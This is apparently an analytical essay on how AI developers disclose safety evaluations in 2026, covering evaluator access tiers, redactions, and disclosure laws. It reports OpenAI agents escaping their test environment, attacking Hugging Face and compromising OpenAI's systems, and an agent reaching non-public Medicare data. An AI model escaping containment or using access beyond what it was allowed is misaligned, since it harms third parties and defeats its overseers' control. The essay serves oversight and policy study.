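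Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
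| Third (METR) | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

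### A conclusion without its evidence

A METR report of November 5 shows how a company can use a right to redact. The report came from a separate project that predated the embedded evaluators. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

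Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

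Proprietary cost explains these redactions well. A company that mainly wanted to hide bad news would have tried to suppress the conclusion, which was awkward for a developer whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. McCandlish's concern about safety explains the redactions equally well, since either motive would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages.

Even so, commercial redactions can make redactions made for other reasons harder to detect. Suppose 30 percent of an evaluator's evidence is alarming and the developer redacts nine tenths of that alarming evidence. If the developer redacts only a tenth of the harmless evidence, the probability that a redacted item is alarming is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If it redacts six tenths of the harmless evidence for commercial reasons, the probability is only 0.39. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of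 the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR acknowledged that the public still has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97.

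In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public wording was true but left out how close the estimate was to 2. Milgrom's extremely skeptical reader would have taken "less than 2" to mean just under 2, and would have been about right. A less suspicious reader might have imagined 1.3. The innocent explanation is that Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, in which case "less than 2" was its best guess.

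### OpenAI's four agreements

While OpenAI was still negotiating, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

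On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The terms differ considerably. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that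 OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

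In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the pre-approved list.

Selection is the closest model here, because a developer can choose the question, the records and the interviewees, and so obtain a favourable report without editing it. But readers can correct for a narrow scope more easily when it is disclosed, and OpenAI published at least the outline of each assessment. A cautious company trying something new with small organisations it doesn't control would probably set similar terms too.

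By late November, Anthropic had given up its veto over METR but kept the right to approve reports from first-tier evaluators. OpenAI had signed short pilots and was still discussing the scope of a second METR assessment and a longer one by Transluce in early 2027.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had let outsiders investigate a serious incident before Altman made his promise. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved.

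Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from July 29 to July 31. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back on August 5 and 6. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on August 15 and 16. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

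OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. The review didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how the company was investigating and fixing the problem. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The reviewers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out in the text.

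The first datasets may have had gaps because OpenAI was still working out what had happened and the amount of material was enormous. The reviewers themselves had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. Because they depended on OpenAI for the records, OpenAI could also have chosen what to leave out. But it twice extended the visit, when it could have ended it after two days if it had been trying to hide the worst transcripts.

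Dependence on future access better explains how the public report took shape. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

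Such pressure can affect even evaluators who don't care about money. METR took no payment for this work, though it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for its experiments. Suppose a blunt report is worth 1 more to the public than a gentle one, and a future investigation is worth 4. If bluntness lowers the chance of another invitation from 90 to 60 percent, the public loses 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, on average, which is more than the 1 it gains. An evaluator who cared only about the public would then write the gentle report, even if the developer had made no threats.

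Readers who know this have reason to think the reviewers might have used stronger language if they hadn't needed another invitation, but can't tell how much stronger or in which passages. Editing in response to comments also has an ordinary purpose, because OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than three visitors and could correct their mistakes. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

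### A British test that didn't happen

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on September 9 for the news site Semafor that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The American testing framework was still unpublished, so British officials couldn't easily judge what an American review would involve.

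The refusal fits the theory of two audiences if one government is likely to learn what the other finds. In June, a single outside partner's report of a flaw had led American officials to restrict two of Anthropic's models. If two institutes each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 51 percent. A developer that feared another suspension might therefore prefer one tester, while a developer that mainly wanted to fix flaws before release would prefer two.

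Anthropic was giving METR access to sensitive internal data in the same weeks, so it can't have been avoiding all outside scrutiny. But METR has no power to take a model off the market.

June's events also suggest an innocent explanation for the refusal. The American order had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, so the company might well hesitate to give a foreign government an unreleased one. If American officials had asked to test the model first, the refusal would be evidence of their wishes, not of a problem with the model.

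### The notice to Australia

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Much of the timeline comes from emails and text messages that the government released in November (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
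|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
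| October 6 | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI's email disclosed that one of its models had got into the system, reported no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, at least 29 days after recording the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI then apologised to Australians, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on September 29.

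At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected, but had since concluded that it was better to give early notice even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

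Kwon's explanation is plausible. OpenAI had found the incident while searching through billions of past test and training runs, and it may not have understood at first what the agent had done. Large organisations can also be slow without any strategic motive. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from one agency to the Prime Minister's office, although the agency had no obvious reason to hide the breach.

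The two-audience model also fits the delay. A private warning would have helped Services Australia fix its portal, but the public was likely to hear of it eventually, and OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. It published its report on that attack two weeks after recording the Medicare incident. A company in that position might delay a warning that it would have given immediately if the warning could stay confidential. Australian officials were also concerned about publicity, and some worried in their messages that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

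Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. As in Dye's model, an agency that doesn't know an incident has happened can infer nothing from a company's silence, so OpenAI could perhaps have stayed silent for good. Its disclosure is evidence against a plan to hide the incident, but weaker evidence if the company expected the news to leak. If being caught hiding a breach would harm a company five times as much as admitting it, even a purely self-interested company will admit it once the chance of exposure is above 20 percent.

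Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI had discovered no further incidents involving Australian websites, and Anthropic testified that it had found none involving the country's government sites. The value of such statements depends on how hard each company looked, because a company that searched very little could truthfully say it had found nothing. OpenAI gave some indication of its effort, saying it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. A requirement to report whatever it found would give a company a reason not to search.

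## Rules for disclosing AI evaluations

In the 2026 disputes, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated most of their disclosures case by case. Meanwhile, governments have written general rules on what developers should reveal about their tests. The table compares five sets of rules as of December 2026.

| Regime | What developers disclose | To whom | Who checks it | All tests or a summary | Maximum penalty |
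|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Documents about models and their evaluation | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can run its own tests | Largely up to the developer | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments, serious incidents | The public, or a state office for incidents and internal risks | The office reviews incident reports, but nobody has to check the tests | Summary | $1 million per violation |
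| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Same, with a different state office | Same as California | Summary | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House Accord | Reports by internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's own board | An auditor that works with the company | Not specified | None |
| US framework for pre-release testing | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Classified tests of cyber abilities | None |

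The two state laws, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, are nearly identical. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own safety framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

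Developers have a lot of freedom to choose what goes into their summaries. Neither law requires a developer to publish how many tests it ran or how many attempts the model had, and it can leave out tests that fall outside the framework. In the urn experiment, forcing senders to fill every slot would have changed almost nothing when they had many balls to choose from. The state laws may similarly have little effect on developers that already publish long model reports, and more effect on developers that publish none.

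Both laws also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban might cover selective reporting of favorable results, but the attorney general would first have to learn what the developer had left out.

New York's final law is weaker than earlier versions. The law dropped a third-party audit and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level.

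These penalties are small compared with what a release can be worth. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and dealing with it would cost the developer $200 million in delays. Skipping the test then saves $10 million on average, ten times the maximum fine for a first violation. Fear of an accident or a lawsuit is probably a stronger reason to test than these fines. The European Commission could impose a larger fine, up to €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in revenue.

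Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would incorporate SB 315 and the California and New York laws, and override state laws. Developers would have a single set of rules, but states could no longer experiment with stricter ones.

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any body in the table. Since August 2, it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Lena objects that the code lets developers decide much of what is relevant, so they can meet its requirements while disclosing little.

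In one of her examples, a model refuses a dangerous task during a test, so the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done the task. OpenAI chose to count refusals by its GPT-6 Astra model as successes, which avoids understating what the model can do. If a model completed 20 tasks out of 100, failed 30 and refused 50, its score would be 70 percent under OpenAI's rule and 20 percent if refusals counted as failures. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, and to have developers report each choice. Readers could then at least tell when two developers had scored the same behaviour differently.

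Both American federal schemes are voluntary. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on September 29. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each of them to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of the four commitments requires publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

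*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order of June 2, sets out the testing framework. Under the order, federal agencies develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, so a developer might reasonably doubt that it can refuse access without consequences.

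### A duty to test

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, a duty to publish results can lead a seller not to test. The state laws partly avoid this problem by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous abilities, and then to follow that framework. However, the developer writes the framework itself and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

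A developer that expects to publish every result therefore has a reason to promise fewer tests. The wording on internal use creates a similar problem, because it requires developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. It might still be breaking its framework, but an official would have to notice the violation.

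Article 55 of Europe's AI Act directly requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks. This closes the gap in principle, although a developer free to choose its method could still pick an easy test.

Incident reporting has a similar problem because the deadline depends on what the developer knows. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's rule makes it harder for a developer to gain time by delaying the conclusion that there was an incident, but neither rule requires a developer to search its records for incidents.

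The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's access to the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have counted, so even the 72-hour rule might not have produced an earlier warning.

### Fixed lists of tests

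A regulator could prevent developers from selecting which results to disclose by requiring the same tests of everyone. Suppose she requires ten tests and sees all ten results. As in the approval game, a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, independently. If she approves models with at least six passes, she approves more than 99 percent of the safe models and fewer than 1 percent of the unsafe ones. The same ten tests barely helped her distinguish safe models from unsafe ones when the developer could show only its best result.

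The list works less well once developers train for it. If about 42 percent of developers with unsafe models train them on the listed tasks until they pass every test, a model with at least six passes is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Above that share, the regulator should refuse even models that reach six passes. A developer that trains this way isn't necessarily dishonest, because it may sincerely believe that fixing the weaknesses its regulator measures has made the model safer.

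The regulator can respond by keeping the tests secret and drawing new ones for each model. The classified tests in the American order have this advantage. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good, and scores from different tests are harder to compare. The order also allows officials to share their assessments with developers, which may gradually reveal what the tests contain.

A fixed list of facts to report about each test is harder to exploit than a fixed list of tests, because a developer can't train its model to improve facts such as the number of attempts, the tools the model had or the scores of human experts. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists facts to report. It would make results easier to interpret, but it wouldn't reveal tests that the developer left out of its report.

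### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers address selective reporting by registering trials before they know the results. An AI developer could likewise register the exact version of its model, the test, the number of attempts and the result that would change its conclusion. If the developer then had to publish every registered result, a regulator could see whether a pass was the only result or the best of ten.

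AI developers can defeat such a register far more easily than drug companies can, because they can try out tests before registering them. A large drug trial takes years and needs many patients, but a developer can often repeat an evaluation overnight. Suppose a developer secretly runs ten versions of a test, finds one that its model passes, and registers only that version. If the model reliably passes again, the register shows one test and one pass. A regulator who trusts the register would put the probability that the model is safe at 0.66, but she should put it at about 0.32, the same as if the register didn't exist.

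The register has then made matters worse, because it makes a selected result look unselected. The regulator could solve this by choosing the version of the test after the developer has fixed its model. An unsafe model would then pass only 20 percent of the time, however many rehearsals it had, unless the developer used the rehearsals to train it.

Another possibility is for the evaluation software to log every run automatically. The log could be enormous, but the regulator wouldn't have to read it all, since a computer could count how often the developer had tried each test. The developer would still control the software, so someone would have to detect runs made outside it. Employees are the most likely to know about such runs, so whistleblower protections are part of the disclosure system. California's law provides a channel for employees' reports, while New York dropped its protections.

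In Dai and colleagues' model, a complete log can hurt an extremely skeptical regulator, who can gain from not knowing how many tests the developer ran. But few receivers in the laboratory experiments were that skeptical, so most regulators are probably better off knowing the number than guessing it.

Registration also needs enforcement. If an AI register had as many gaps as the American register of clinical trials, developers with bad results could withhold them and appear merely late.

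### Who pays the tester

Outside testers can choose tests the developer wouldn't, but they may hesitate to report bad news if the developer can replace them. Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate after an experiment assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund, although other changes happened at the same time. The Accord does neither, since no common body appoints the auditor each company works with. A company that disliked a report could presumably hire a different auditor the following year.

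New York's law will charge large developers a share of the cost of the office that administers it, so the office's income won't depend on pleasing any one of them. This is only a partial remedy, because the office mainly receives and reviews documents. The arrangement would be much closer to Gujarat's if the fee also paid for testers and the office assigned them.

Government testers don't depend on a developer for their pay, but they may face other pressures. CAISI, the American testing centre, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings in deference to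 the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money.

A tester's independence depends on access as much as on pay. A tester that needs an invitation to evaluate the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged. The American framework gives the government access only if the developer agrees, and developers sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit a model to the British institute. Article 92 of the European act lets the AI Office run an evaluation without an invitation, but it is unclear whether the office has enough skilled staff to use that power well.

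### Proof that a test took place

Secure hardware and cryptography can reduce the need to trust the developer or the tester. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that protects its contents even from the computer's owner. To attest an evaluation, the developer and the tester load the model, the questions and the grading program into the enclave. The enclave computes a *hash* of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the model. It then runs the test and signs a certificate containing the hashes and the score. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the model or the questions.

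A zero-knowledge proof can do a similar job with mathematics instead of sealed hardware. The developer publishes the model's hash and proves that a model with that hash produced the reported answers, again without revealing the model.

Either method could settle some of the disputes about published scores. If the released model has the same hash as the tested one, for example, customers know that they are using the version that was tested. An enclave could also test a secret model on secret questions, so that the developer couldn't train on the questions and the tester couldn't copy the model.

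The tools are still expensive to use on large models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the tools probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time.

Cheaper tools wouldn't stop developers from choosing which results to disclose. A developer could obtain ten valid certificates, publish the one that records a pass and delete the other nine. The enclave could number the runs, but the developer could run the test outside it first, or change a few unimportant numbers in the model to give it a new hash. A valid certificate also doesn't show that the test was useful. Attestation therefore works best when someone other than the developer chooses the test and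 receives every certificate directly.

### Tiered access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common three-level scale for how much access outside evaluators get. Europe's code requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and they believe their levels match the standards it mentions.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
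|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some of its internal workings | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all of it and retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

Giving evaluators more access can reveal abilities that questions alone would miss. It can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat tests that give surprising results. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo and the British institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Charnock and colleagues describe assessments that last more than 20 working days.

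The risks grow with access too. Even at the second level, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file an auditor opens, and supervised reading rooms. A small company might not have the staff to run these safeguards.

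The scale would make a report easier to interpret, since "outside experts found no danger" means much less at AL1 than at AL3. Choosing the level is harder, because AL1 may suit a low-risk model, but the evaluation is supposed to find out whether the model is low-risk, and the developer knows most about that beforehand. A developer with something to hide would call its new model a minor update. Letting the evaluator or a regulator raise the level after a worrying first result would reduce this problem. Anthropic's three tiers don't address it, because they depend on how far the company trusts the evaluator rather than how dangerous the model may be.

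### Public or confidential

Developers can disclose information about their tests to everyone or only to officials. The American framework is at the confidential extreme, since even its rules are secret. Axios reported in August that the White House didn't plan to publish them, which would leave outside companies, researchers and allied governments to guess how the process worked (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

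The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text of the government's AI evaluation framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later it had received 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework.

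Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of those records and its reasons for withholding them. For 28 letters and emails naming trusted partners, the government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information, because the names came from companies' customer lists. For the framework, it cited national security, the same cybersecurity law and the privacy of internal deliberations, but not business confidentiality. So trade secrecy, the argument developers use most often, isn't an official reason for keeping the rules themselves secret.

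The best case for confidentiality is that revealing that a model can break into a certain kind of system could help criminals before anyone has repaired it. A column in Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. The columnist admits that secret tests don't inspire confidence, but suspects that the government has little to hide because the science of testing is still young.

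This defence applies to results and test questions much more than to rules. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute accepts that officials should withhold details that could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide which models the framework covers or the criteria for judging them. Without that information, he argues, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or because its developer had friends in government.

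The secrecy also doesn't apply equally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). So the companies with the most to gain from knowing the rules know at least some of them, while smaller rivals and independent researchers don't.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the broadest argument for publication. She helped review the Hugging Face attack but writes in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verifying developers' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and to publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can form their own views.

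She expects three benefits. Developers would learn how their rivals train and monitor models, something that legal and social barriers make hard to discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could influence its standards. And readers could tell good evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones, because they would see the evidence behind each conclusion. Developers who pay for their own evaluations would then gain less from hiring a lenient evaluator.

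The first benefit conflicts with the usual view that helping rivals learn is a drawback of disclosure. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that the details removed from METR's report could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. He and Cotra can both be right, because learning how a company monitors its AI agents mostly helps rivals to be careful, while learning how it speeds up research mostly helps them to race. Some evidence does both, and the developer usually decides how to classify it.

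Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time make complete openness impossible. The Hugging Face reviewers, for example, published a description of their methods but not their code or the instructions they gave to their AI assistants.

Publishing an evaluation report can greatly increase the scrutiny it receives. Suppose each outside expert who reads it has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If 30 experts read it independently, there is about a 79 percent chance that at least one will notice. With three officials who each have a 20 percent chance, the figure is only 49 percent. But a single malicious reader could use a published recipe for an attack, so this argument supports publishing scores, methods and the number of runs, but not dangerous questions and answers.

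Incidents call for a different balance between public and private disclosure. In Farrell and Gibbons's theory, a company may not admit a flaw in public that it would have reported in private. California and New York follow this logic. They keep incident reports and assessments of internal risks out of public records, while risk summaries for released models are public. California's office will publish anonymous totals of incidents every year from 2027, and New York's from 2028. These totals will show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers can't use them to decide which developer to avoid.

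Both state laws also let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers know that something is missing. It must keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires an official to compare the two versions, though checking a sample would take little work. If 20 of 100 redactions were improper, an official who checked ten at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one.
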